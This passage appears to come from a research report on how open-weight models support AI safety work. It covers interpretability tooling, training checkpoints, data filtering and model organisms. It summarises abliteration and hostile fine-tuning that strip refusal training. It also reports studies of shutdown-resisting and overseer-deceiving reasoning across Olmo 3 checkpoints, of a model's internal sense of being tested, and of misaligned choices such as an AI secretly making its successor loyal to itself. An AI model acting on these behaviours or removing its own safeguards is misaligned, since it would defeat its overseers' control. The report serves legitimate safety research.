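The same permanence is the main argument against releasing strong models. A developer who discovers misuse can't withdraw the weights, and anyone with modest skills can remove the safety training. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, found about 7,000 models on Hugging Face labeled "uncensored" or "abliterated". Abliteration erases the direction in a model's activations that is tied to refusing. The technique is based on a 2024 interpretability paper by safety researchers.

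Some harm from open models is already clear. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity cited by Casper, found that offenders prefer open models for making child abuse images because the models run offline, without moderation. The evidence on cyberattacks is more mixed. The House committees cite an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest model could build complete exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release five months earlier. The committees estimate that removing the Zhipu model's safeguards would take a few thousand dollars of computing. They also describe attacks on South Korean banks in which the intruder reportedly used a tool running on a DeepSeek model. It is unclear whether a closed model would have worked just as well for that attacker.

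Technical protection remains weak. Casper says the best safety training withstands at most a couple of hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. In one project he took part in, removing dangerous biology from the pretraining data worked about ten times better, but he calls it a proof of concept.

Casper nevertheless thinks it is hard to overstate how much open weights help safety research. In his own field, for example, researchers need a model's weights to test whether its safeguards survive tampering. His argument is strong for models small enough for most outsiders to run. It is weaker for each new record-setting release, because the added danger may be large and many safety experiments would work nearly as well on a smaller model. Experiments on behaviour that appears only in the strongest models do need those models.

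Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it for malicious tasks to gauge the added danger, and concluded that the release would not be substantially more dangerous than existing models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, point out that no outside body oversaw this decision, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similar models within weeks without publishing comparable tests. They propose stricter conditions for more capable models, with some weights available only to verified users. Independent researchers would then have to get verified to use those weights, which may be difficult without a university or company affiliation.

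## Reading and changing a model's internals with TransformerLens, nnsight and similar libraries

A researcher running an open model on a rented GPU can read its answers, but the standard software throws away most activations as soon as the next layer has used them. To see or change them, she has to insert her own code partway through the calculation.

### What a hook does

Most open models are programs written with PyTorch, a free machine-learning library. A PyTorch model consists of nested modules, such as a layer, the attention part of that layer, and each matrix in the attention part. A researcher can attach a function, called a hook, to one of these modules. Every time the module runs, PyTorch passes the hook the numbers going in or coming out. The hook can save a copy of these numbers or return different ones, which the rest of the model then uses.

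*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes an example using Llama 3.1 8B and the prompt "The truth is the". A hook sets three of the thousands of hidden activations in one MLP to 10 at the last token. This reverses the meaning of the model's continuation, for instance from "truth" to "lie".

That hook takes six lines of code, which is manageable for one experiment on one model. Reusing it on another model is harder because developers name and arrange their modules differently. The matrix in the example is called `down_proj` in Llama and `c_proj` in GPT-2. Ordinary hooks also reach only the inputs and outputs of modules, according to the documentation of graphpatch, a smaller patching library. To reach a value computed in the middle of a module, such as how much weight an attention head gives to each earlier token, a researcher may have to rewrite part of the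 model. If she forgets to remove a hook, she may not notice, because it alters every later run without causing an error.

### A patching experiment from start to finish

Activation patching tests whether an activation causes a behaviour by replacing it with the corresponding activation from another run. The standard teaching example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, "Mary". A model can solve the task with a simple rule, by finding the names, dropping the one that occurs twice and outputting the other.

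GPT-2 small, the version with 124 million parameters, does this well. Across 100,000 generated sentences, it rated the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which uses the same model and task, reports only 79.7% accuracy. The most likely reason is stricter scoring, since the model sometimes rates a word like "the" or "them" above both names.

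TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo* is a notebook by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda that anyone can run in a browser. It repeats the study in a quick form with eight prompts in four pairs. In one pair, the first prompt is "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", which should continue with "Mary". The second ends with "Mary gave the bag to" and should continue with "John". Every prompt has 15 tokens, including a beginning-of-text marker, and every name is a single token, so position 10, counting from 0, always holds the second mention of the giver. Without this alignment, a patch could put an activation in the wrong place.

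The score is the logit difference $D$, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. On the eight prompts it ranges from 1.72 to 5.77 and averages 3.55, which makes the right name about $e^{3.55} \approx 35$ times as probable as the wrong one. Wang and colleagues measured 3.56 on their 100,000 sentences. The close match is partly luck, because the scores vary so widely across the eight prompts.

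Taking a difference removes anything that raises both names equally, such as the model's prediction that a name should come next. GPT-2 small also slightly favours "John" over "Mary" whatever the sentence, but using each sentence in both versions cancels out this bias across the pair.

The experiment then has three kinds of run. In the clean run, the model processes the prompts as they stand, and the software saves all the activations. In the corrupted run, each prompt swaps places with its partner while the answers stay as they were, so the model now favours the wrong name and the score is −3.55. It had to be exactly the negative of the clean score, because these are the same eight prompts in a different order. In a patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompts again, but a hook overwrites one activation with its clean version. For the residual stream at position 10, the hook looks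 like this:

```python
def patch(stream, hook):
    stream[:, 10, :] = clean[hook.name][:, 10, :]
    return stream
```

Here `clean` holds the saved activations, and the colons stand for all eight prompts and all 768 numbers in the stream. The software attaches the function for one run and then removes it. To make the results easier to read, the notebook rescales each patched score:

$$s = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} + 3.55}{7.10}$$

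A value of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the right answer. If a patch left the two names equally likely, $D_{\text{patched}}$ would be 0 and $s$ would be 0.5. The value can fall below 0 if a patch makes the corrupted answer worse, or rise above 1 if it improves on the clean run.

Some results are known in advance, so they are a good check on the code. Before the first layer, the two runs differ only in the token at position 10. Patching the stream at that position before the first layer turns the corrupted run into the clean run, so $s$ must be 1. Patching any earlier position must give $s = 0$, because the activations there are identical in both runs.

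GPT-2 small has 12 layers, so trying every layer and position takes 12 × 15 = 180 patched runs. In the early layers, only position 10 matters. Around layers 7 and 8 (also counting from 0), the effect moves to the last token, and from then on patching that token restores nearly the whole answer. The tokens in between hardly matter at any layer. Patching the attention and MLP parts separately shows that the attention parts matter most. The MLP in layer 0 is an exception, but Nanda suspects it matters for nearly every task, because later layers seem to read the input tokens through it.

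Another 144 runs, one for each attention head, narrow the effect down to a few heads. A researcher can separately patch a head's attention pattern (the weights it gives to each position) and its values (the information it takes from those positions). In the table, head 9.9 means head 9 in layer 9.

| Heads | Where their output matters | Which patch has the effect | Probable job |
|---|---|---|---|
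| 3.0, 5.5, 6.9 | Second mention of the giver | Attention pattern | Detect that this name has occurred before |
| 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Last token | Values | Carry that information to the last token |
| 9.9, 10.7, 11.10 | Last token | Attention pattern | Find the other name and change its logit |

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 lower the model's score for the right answer. Wang and colleagues found the same and speculated that such heads help by making the model's predictions less confident, since training penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

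The job descriptions in the last column claim more than the patches show. Nanda points out in *Attribution Patching* that the experiment shows where the model keeps the information about who the giver is, but not how the model uses it. The heads in layers 7 and 8 might carry the information that a name is repeated. They could equally carry the name "John" itself, with the model working out only at the last token that it should avoid that name. The experiment also cannot find the parts that recognise names or detect that the sentence calls for one, because both prompts need those parts equally. What a patch can reveal depends on the prompts, so it makes sense to try several pairs, for example with the order of the first two names reversed.

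*How to use and interpret activation patching* explains that the direction of the patch also matters. Putting clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while putting corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the activations they replace are necessary for it. The answers can differ if the model has another component that does the same job.

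GPT-2 small does have backup heads for this task. When Wang and colleagues disabled the heads that normally copy the name to the output, other heads that had done little before took over. Their analysis was much more careful than the notebook. They worked backwards from the output using path patching, which changes a head's effect on one chosen later component and leaves its other effects alone. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. It does most of the task by itself but fails their hardest tests of whether it is complete, and they left the MLPs largely unexplored. A beginner can find the outline of this circuit quickly, but it took a research team to produce even this incomplete account of one small skill.

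Patching also becomes slow on bigger models, because every patch needs its own run. GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, has 1,200 heads, so testing each one at 100 positions would take 120,000 runs. Nanda's attribution patching estimates all of them from one clean run, one corrupted run and one backward pass, which computes the gradient $\partial D / \partial a$ of the score with respect to every activation $a$:

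$$\Delta D \approx (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \frac{\partial D}{\partial a}$$

He puts the saving at roughly 30,000 times in this case. The approximation assumes that the score changes linearly with the activation. It works fairly well for single heads but badly for the whole residual stream, so he recommends it for finding candidates to test with real patches.

A safety researcher can follow the same steps with a different pair of prompts, such as two similar requests, only one of which the model refuses.

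### TransformerLens

Nanda wrote TransformerLens in 2022, after he left Anthropic's interpretability team and tried to do independent research. He recalls in his note on TransformerLens that there was good free software for using and training models, but hardly any for working out how they compute their answers. He modelled the library's main features on Garcon, an internal Anthropic tool, so people outside the company could now use similar features for free.

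The original design contained a single transformer program, and somebody had to translate each new kind of model into it. Activations then had the same names and shapes in every model, so a researcher could write an experiment for GPT-2 and run it on Llama by changing one line. The library also rearranged the weights on loading to make the internals easier to analyse without changing the model's predictions.

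Translating each new architecture into TransformerLens took considerable work, and any small difference from the original could introduce a bug that distorted results unnoticed. Meyer wrote in *TransformerLens 2.0* that missing models were among users' most common complaints, and expected the problem to get much worse as developers released more models. Version 2 covered roughly two dozen model families.

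Version 3.0, released on 17 April 2026, drops the single program. The library now runs the original code from Hugging Face and wraps it in an adapter (Larson, 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0*). The adapter records which module of the original is the attention part, which is the MLP and so on, and attaches hooks with the same names in every model. One adapter serves every model with the same architecture, including the many fine-tuned copies of Llama and Qwen, so the release covered about 9,000 models across 48 architectures.

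According to TransformerLens' migration guide, version 3.0 leaves a model's weights as the developer published them unless the researcher turns on a compatibility mode. Most older code still runs without this mode, but an analysis that splits the difference between two logits into the contributions of individual attention heads can give different numbers, with no error message. The total difference stays the same. At its release, version 3.0 also lacked a supported way to spread a model over several GPUs, so it suited models that fit on one.

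For a small group, TransformerLens mainly saves programming time. It also makes the necessary know-how easier to acquire, because the free course ARENA teaches interpretability through TransformerLens exercises with solutions, including one on the indirect-object task. Small projects appeared early. In one listed in the TransformerLens gallery, Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak studied how a four-layer transformer completes the documentation of Python functions.

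All of this has depended on very few people. Bryce Meyer, a software engineer, took over as main maintainer after Joseph Bloom, Nanda's co-author on the library, asked whether he was interested. He worked on it part time at first, and found volunteer contributions that had long gone unanswered. In 2025 he sought money for the redesign on Manifund, a site where donors fund charitable projects. He asked for $10,000 for two months of his own work and $3,000 for a contributor he was mentoring. His goal was $30,000 to keep the library going through the rest of the year. Nanda paid for the two months. A supporter commented that more than 500 public code repositories depended on the library, including some from Meta and the safety organisations Redwood Research, METR and Apollo Research.

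Meyer later reported that he had funding to work full-time until the end of 2025. He then had to step back, and Jonah Larson, another engineer, became the main maintainer in February 2026 and finished the release. The library could easily have stalled instead, leaving much of other people's research stuck with ageing models. Larson is also building a tool that has Claude draft new adapters, which should reduce the work needed to support each new architecture.

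### nnsight and NDIF

TransformerLens doesn't help a group whose model is too large for its hardware. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, most of them at Northeastern University, built nnsight for such groups. They had also surveyed interpretability papers and found that most used models far weaker than the best open ones.

Python normally runs each line of code as soon as it reaches it. In nnsight, a researcher writes her changes to the model inside a marked block, and the software waits until the block is finished before running them, which is called deferred execution. In the version that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, the software turns the block into an intervention graph, a list of operations with arrows showing which numbers each one uses. Arrows lead from the model to the researcher's operations when she reads the output of layer 16, for example, and back to the model when she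 overwrites it. The graph can't contain a loop, so she can't use an activation from layer 20 to change layer 10 in the same run.

Because the graph is a small text file, she can store it with her paper or send it to another computer. With the option `remote=True`, nnsight sends it to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which keeps large models loaded on shared GPUs. NDIF runs the model with her changes and returns only the results she marked for saving. Garcon ran whatever code a researcher wrote, which made sharing a model unsafe, so each user needed a separate copy. NDIF restricts experiments to graphs of known operations, so many users can share one copy.

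Delaying execution made nnsight harder to debug because an error could appear long after the line that caused it. In June 2025, NDIF announced version 0.5, a redesign that lets researchers run any code inside the block and makes debugging easier.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared nnsight with three other libraries on a machine with four H100 data-centre GPUs. Their patching test used 32 examples of the indirect-object task. Baukit is a small set of tools for reading and editing activations on one's own machine. Pyvene lets a researcher describe a set of interventions in a configuration and apply it to any PyTorch model.

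| Library | Loading GPT-2 XL | Loading Llama 3.1 8B | Patching GPT-2 XL | Patching Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| baukit | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 0.073 s | 0.352 s |
| pyvene | 3.1 s | 5.7 s | 0.074 s | 0.348 s |
| TransformerLens | 9.0 s | 20.6 s | 0.205 s | 0.332 s |
| nnsight | 3.5 s | 6.0 s | 0.073 s | 0.335 s |

Patching speeds were about the same, except that TransformerLens took nearly three times as long on GPT-2 XL. It also took about three times as long to load a model, probably because it was converting the weights. Version 3.0 no longer converts them by default, so the gap may have shrunk. Even the old delay was only about 15 seconds per session, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues sensibly advise choosing a library by its features.

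They also compared a local machine with NDIF, using OPT models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. On the local machine, loading time grew almost in proportion to model size. On NDIF it was negligible because the model was already loaded, but communication added a roughly constant delay to every experiment. Running remotely was faster from about 3 billion parameters upwards. This threshold hardly matters for a group without suitable GPUs, since the alternative is not running the experiment at all.

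In spring 2026, NDIF's home page, *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, listed Llama 3.1 405B, gpt-oss-20B, GPT-J and the image generator FLUX.1-Schnell. Its sign-up page also lists smaller Llama 3.1 models and DeepSeek-R1 models. Neither page lists the Chinese models with more than a trillion parameters, though NDIF can load other models on demand, including training checkpoints. Access to Llama 3.1 405B probably saves the most money, because few small groups could afford the hardware to run it themselves.

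The US National Science Foundation funds the service, which is free to use. NDIF's *The Fabric* restricts the publicly funded hardware to people in education and research who have an American affiliation or collaborator. Others can still use nnsight on their own machines. A researcher can develop an experiment on a small model on her own computer, then run nearly the same code on a large one. She can't run it on closed GPT or Claude models, because their developers would have to host such a service themselves.

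### Sparse autoencoders and other shared parts

Patching identifies which activations matter, but an activation is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers with no obvious meaning. Examining the numbers individually seldom helps, because most respond to many unrelated things. This probably happens because a model represents far more concepts than it has neurons.

A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation as a short list of active features, in the hope that each has a meaning people can recognise. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, give the general form. The network turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list $z$, and then uses $z$ to rebuild the original as closely as it can:

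$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $f$ allows no negative values. In its simplest form, it replaces them with 0. The list $z$ is often 32 times as long as $h$ or longer, which for GPT-2 small would mean about 25,000 features for 768 numbers. Training usually minimises a sum of two terms:

$$\text{loss} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

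The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises active features. The researcher chooses $\lambda$ to set the balance. A larger $\lambda$ means fewer features are active at once, but the reconstruction is less accurate.

To find out what a feature means, a researcher runs a large collection of text through the model and looks at the passages where the feature is strongest. One feature in Google's Gemma 2, for example, seems to respond to the ends of plural subjects, as in "the keys on the cabinet". Another language model often writes the label that describes the feature. Researchers disagree about how to judge these labels and how much the features reveal about what the model really does.

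Training these networks is expensive, because each needs activations from a very large number of tokens and a researcher may want one for every layer. At two bytes per number, a single layer of Llama 3 8B produces about 8 terabytes of activations per billion tokens. But many studies can use the same network, so it makes sense to train it once and publish it. Google DeepMind did this in 2024 with Gemma Scope, a large collection for the Gemma 2 models, and later with Gemma Scope 2 for Gemma 3. A group that can study its question in one of these Gemma models can skip the training and start with the features.

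SAELens, a free library by Joseph Bloom, is for groups that need to train their own sparse autoencoders, for instance on a model for which nobody has trained any. Some of its code was part of TransformerLens until version 2.0, when it moved to SAELens. Neuronpedia, a website by Johnny Lin, lets people look up features and their labels without writing code.

Circuit-tracer, which Hanna and colleagues built in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, helps researchers trace how features across a model's layers lead to its answer. Features from one layer are not enough to show this, because many active features have no influence on the answer and features in other layers also contribute. The tool uses transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP's output from its input. Given a prompt, it produces a graph of the features that contributed to the next word and how strongly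 each affected the others. The researcher then labels the important features, groups similar ones, and tests her interpretation by changing the features.

Hanna and colleagues used it to reproduce an Anthropic finding from other models. They asked the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained features for Texas between Dallas and Austin, which suggests that the model first works out the state and then its capital. To test this, they multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set features for California to ten times their strength in a similar prompt about Oakland. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%. This is good evidence that the features can steer the answer, but weaker evidence of how much the model normally relies on them, because the changes were far larger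 than anything in a normal run.

All this can run in a free Google Colab session with a 15-gigabyte GPU. Neuronpedia users can do it without programming for Gemma 2 2B and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model. A group with its own hardware can analyse models of up to 14 billion parameters, whereas earlier free software was limited to 2 billion. Ready-made transcoders exist for several Qwen 3 models, a small Llama and Gemma 2 2B. A group studying any other model has to train its own transcoders, and a full set is often much larger than the model itself.

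Circuit-tracer holds the attention patterns fixed to make the calculation exact, so its graphs often miss the reasons a head attended to one token rather than another. In the indirect-object task, those reasons make up most of the mechanism, so patching would be the better tool. In some graphs, error terms also account for much of the calculation. These terms stand for whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce.

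Each graph covers a single prompt, and nobody yet knows how to combine many of them into an account of a whole behaviour. Researchers must also label the features by hand, which is slow. Anthropic's researchers had used such graphs to examine individual cases of refusals and jailbreaks, but as of November 2025 Hanna and colleagues knew of no systematic study of either.

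## Using saved training checkpoints to find when a behaviour arises

Patching and circuit tracing show how a finished model produces an answer, but not when it learned to do so or from what text. A chat model that flatters its users may have learned this from web pages in pretraining, from example answers in fine-tuning, or from the later feedback of people who liked being flattered. Each would need a different fix.

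The finished weights can't settle the question because they are a running total. If $\theta_0$ stands for the random starting weights and $\Delta_t$ for the change at training step $t$, the weights after $T$ steps are:

$$\theta_T = \theta_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_t$$

A published model contains only the final weights, which many different training histories could have produced. Checkpoints save the weights from earlier steps. If a behaviour is absent at step 10,000 and present at step 11,000, it appeared in between, and a researcher who has the training text from those steps can look there for the cause. The cause may also lie earlier if the behaviour built up slowly before it became visible. Researchers can test a suspected cause more firmly by going back to a checkpoint and repeating the rest of the training with different text.

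### Pythia

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) sets out what such studies require. The models and their training data must be public. Each model must have many checkpoints, and researchers must be able to match each checkpoint to the exact data used up to that point. Every model must be trained on the data in the same order. The models should also share one design and come in a wide range of sizes. No earlier model family met all these conditions. For example, some OPT models had only two public checkpoints, and some BLOOM models had eight.

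EleutherAI therefore trained a family of models, Pythia, for this purpose. Pythia comes in eight sizes: 70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion, 1.4 billion, 2.8 billion, 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained two models of each size, one on the Pile, its public collection of English text, and the other on a copy with near-duplicate documents removed. Each of the 16 models trained for 143,000 steps of 2,097,152 tokens, or about 300 billion tokens. The deduplicated Pile has only 207 billion tokens, so the models trained on it went through it about one and a half times.

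Each model has 154 checkpoints: the random starting weights, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one at every thousandth step from 1,000 to 143,000. The closely spaced early checkpoints show in detail the start of training, when a model's predictions improve fastest. At two bytes per weight, a full set of checkpoints takes up about 50 gigabytes for the 160-million-parameter model and 3.7 terabytes for the largest.

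EleutherAI's instructions, copied on ecosyste.ms, show how to load a checkpoint by giving its step number. They also describe a script that rebuilds the training batches from the published data, so a researcher can print the exact text the model received at, say, step 70,000. Resuming training properly also requires the optimizer state, a file that holds the running averages that determine the size of each update. EleutherAI posted this file only for the final step and asked researchers to email for those from earlier steps.

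### Three experiments on Pythia

Biderman and colleagues first tested whether the pronouns in the training text affect gender bias. They took models with 7% of their training left (21 billion tokens), replaced masculine pronouns in the remaining text with feminine ones, and finished training. They did this with models of four sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also tried changing the pronouns in the last 21% of training. Everything else in the text and its order stayed the same, so the pronouns are by far the most likely cause of any difference.

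The retrained models of every size made fewer stereotyped choices on WinoBias, which tests whether a model matches pronouns to occupations in stereotyped ways. The 6.9-billion-parameter model went from favouring the stereotype to favouring its opposite. Scores on CrowS-Pairs also fell, but they varied so much during training that the team could not tell whether the bias was changing or the test was unreliable.

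The next experiment was about memorisation, which matters for safety because a model may repeat private text. Some of the team expected a model to memorise more of the text it receives late in training. They gave the 12-billion-parameter models the first 32 tokens of every training sequence and counted a sequence as memorised if the model produced the next 32 exactly. If position makes no difference, the number $N$ of memorised sequences in a batch should follow a Poisson distribution with a constant rate $\lambda$:

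$$P(N = k) = \frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}$$

The counts fitted this distribution very well. If late text had been much easier to memorise, the rate of memorisation would have risen during training and the counts would have been more spread out. A developer therefore can't protect sensitive text by placing it early in training. Biderman and colleagues suggest placing it there anyway, because the developer can then notice any memorisation before training ends.

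They also examined how the frequency of a term in the training data affects accuracy. They asked the models questions such as "What is 24 times 18?" and counted how often the first number had appeared in the data up to each checkpoint. They did the same for names in trivia questions. After about 65,000 steps, 45% of the way through training, models with 2.8 billion parameters or more began to do better on frequent terms than on rare ones. Smaller models mostly never did, perhaps partly because those below 1 billion parameters got few answers right at any stage, on frequent or rare terms.

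*Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, a post on a personal website, presents evidence that Pythia's "deduplicated" 2.8-billion-parameter model was trained on the standard Pile. Its author restarted training from step 0 on both versions of the dataset, and the standard version consistently produced weights closer to the published ones. A 70-million-parameter control model showed the opposite pattern, as expected. The author calls the evidence "convincing but not conclusive". If the post is right, the term counts for the 2.8-billion-parameter model came from the wrong dataset, though the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models showed the same change.

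The post also reports that some files for the standard 2.8-billion-parameter model held the same weights at every step, so a researcher using them would have concluded that nothing changed during training. EleutherAI was fixing the files when the post appeared, but it is still worth checking that two checkpoints differ before comparing them.

### Repeating the training run

Each original Pythia model comes from a single training run, so a surprising result could be an accident of its starting weights or the order of its data. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine more models at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, and published about 7,000 new checkpoints. Each run used a different random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and data order.

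The runs developed in much the same way. Accuracy rose above chance around step 1,000, close to when earlier researchers had seen induction heads form. Only two of the 50 runs ended with unusual accuracy. Both were at 410 million parameters, and in both the training error had jumped partway through.

Individual answers were much less stable. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between runs with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and it settled at only about 0.5. Scores on gender bias tests also varied widely between seeds, which they attribute to poor tests rather than real differences in bias. A small change in CrowS-Pairs score after retraining a single run is therefore hard to interpret. The WinoBias result is stronger because the change was in the same direction at four model sizes.

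Changing the seed normally changes both the starting weights and the data order. EleutherAI's collection on Hugging Face includes 160-million-parameter runs in which only the starting weights differ, so researchers can separate their effects. But the collection has no repeated runs above 410 million parameters, so researchers can't use it to check whether the change at 65,000 steps would happen again.

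### From Pythia to OLMo

Pythia is now old and weak. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, the largest Pythia model scores around chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and can handle only 2,048 tokens at a time. Pythia models also have no chat training, so researchers who want to study refusals must first train them to refuse. The inventors of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, had to fine-tune Pythia 2.8B before using it for dialogue. Pythia is still useful for studying pretraining. For example, *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) describes resuming training of the 160-million-parameter model from step 50,000 with invented facts mixed into the original data.

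The main successors come from Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit. *OLMo* (2024) describes models of 1 and 7 billion parameters, released with more than 500 checkpoints and tools for looking up the data used at each step. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe the November 2025 release of data, code and checkpoints from every stage, including training on example answers, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. Training the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, which they price at $2.75 million. An updated version performs about as well as Qwen 3 32B on many benchmarks, so a fully open model no longer has to be far behind other open models of the same size.

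| Family | Sizes | Training tokens | Checkpoints | Chat or reasoning training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (2023) | 8, from 70 million to 12 billion | 300 billion | 154 per model | No |
| PolyPythias (2025) | 5, from 14 to 410 million, ten runs each | 300 billion | 154 per run | No |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | 7 and 32 billion | About 6 trillion | From every stage | Yes |
| Olmicro (November 2026) | 5, from 275 million to 2.7 billion | 0.6 to 5.3 trillion | 1,707 in total | No |

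Olmicro is Ai2's modern replacement for Pythia, but it is less suited to some comparisons. Its larger models were trained on more data, so a difference between two models may come from their size or their data. Four-fifths of its layers are recurrent instead of ordinary attention layers, so interpretability software written for transformers may need changes.

Studying checkpoints takes far less compute than producing them. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) covers 37 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and 20 of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, and its main experiments took about six hours on Apple hardware.

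Few developers publish checkpoints from the stages after pretraining, though these stages matter most for refusals and flattery. Ettinger and colleagues point out that open-weight releases usually contain only final models, and that Alibaba never released the base version of Qwen 3 32B. Even Ai2 used to publish few post-training checkpoints. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists seven for the 7-billion-parameter chat version of OLMo 2, including the final one.

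### Safety changes between training stages

Outsiders can use Olmo 3's checkpoints to see safety improve and worsen during these later stages. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested the theory that systems with almost any goal will tend to resist shutdown, gather resources and deceive their overseers, because doing so helps with most goals. Reinforcement learning trains a model to achieve a goal, so it might encourage such behaviour. The researchers gave 76 tasks to 16 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, and GPT-4o judged whether each response contained reasoning of this kind.

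| Checkpoint | Responses with such reasoning | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| After training on example answers | 25.0% | 16–36% |
| After preference tuning | 38.2% | 28–49% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 34–58% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 13–32% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 5–20% |

Someone with only the first and last of these models would have seen the rate fall by half and missed the rise in between. The peak at step 200 may be noise, since the neighbouring checkpoints scored 34.2% and 38.2%, and a second judge model agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of the responses at that step. The later decline is more convincing because it continues over many checkpoints, but the experiment cut off responses at 1,024 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model. If the reasoning got longer during training, some of the decline could come from cut-off responses.

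Preference tuning also made Olmo 3 less safe by a more direct measure. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports how often twelve Olmo 3 checkpoints answered harmful requests unsafely. On the SORRY-Bench test, the rate was 39.0% for the base model and 3.0% for the chat version after training on example answers. Preference tuning with DPO then raised the rate, which was 3.9% after reinforcement learning. The rate for the reasoning version was 8.9% after training on example answers, then also rose before falling to 7.6% by the end of training.

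According to Ai2, the interpretability company Goodfire found a likely reason for part of the increase in harmful compliance in the preference data, which is also public. In some pairs, the answer marked as better went along with a harmful request and the other discouraged it. Goodfire then tested changes to the data to address the problem. It also found shifts that nobody would have thought to test for, such as a greater willingness to write fan fiction in which a character's flatulence kills fish. Ai2's account gives no figures and promotes its own models, but this kind of work does need the individual training examples as well as the checkpoints.

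Heidari and colleagues found that the direction separating tests from real use in Olmo 3's activations was almost identical after training on example answers, after preference tuning and after reasoning training, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998.

### Changing the pretraining data

Checkpoints show when a behaviour appeared, but the best evidence that certain text caused it comes from training with and without that text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for text about dangerous biology, training several models with the same architecture as Pythia 6.9B on 550 billion tokens each. In the strictest version, they removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspect terms, which was about 8% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, they ran a small classifier on some of the flagged documents and restored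 those it labelled harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the compute used.

Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the standard multiple-choice test of related knowledge, so O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could guess without reading them. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on the remaining questions, but about equally well on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the material filtered out of their training data, far more than earlier defences had withstood. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly weakened a rival defence added after training, but did not affect the filtered models.

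Filtering limits only what a model knows. The filtered models could still use the relevant passage when it was in the prompt, and no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with such passages. Filtering is also poorly suited to preventing behaviour such as deception, which doesn't depend on a small body of specialist facts.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied behaviour instead of knowledge. They tested whether stories and articles about dangerous AI make models behave badly. Each test question describes a situation and offers an AI assistant two actions, one of which is misaligned, such as secretly making its successor loyal to itself. The baseline, the unfiltered Deep Ignorance model, chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. A model trained without most text about AI chose it 31% of the time, and one trained with extra synthetic documents about well-behaved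 AI chose it 9% of the time.

Extra documents about misbehaving AI had a weaker effect. They raised the rate of misaligned choices to 51%, but made no difference on questions about situations the documents did not cover. After further training on example answers and preferences, the model trained on these documents did better than the baseline. Documents about well-behaved AI reduced misaligned choices on the uncovered questions too, from 40% to 6%, and most of the benefit lasted through the later training. The evidence that good examples help is therefore stronger than the evidence that bad ones harm. But choosing between two written options is an easy test and may not predict what a model does when it can act.

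Each of these runs took about 20,000 GPU-hours, or $40,000 at the $2 an hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume. Small groups can rarely afford several such runs, though they can train much smaller models from scratch. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding the documents only in the last tenth of base training, which a group starting from a published checkpoint could repeat for perhaps $4,000.

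## Fine-tuning open models to produce the behaviour under study

Repeating even the last part of pretraining costs thousands of dollars, but a researcher can fine-tune a small published model for a few dollars. Safety researchers often use fine-tuning to make a model worse on purpose. They call the result a model organism, after the fruit flies and mice that biologists study in place of other animals.

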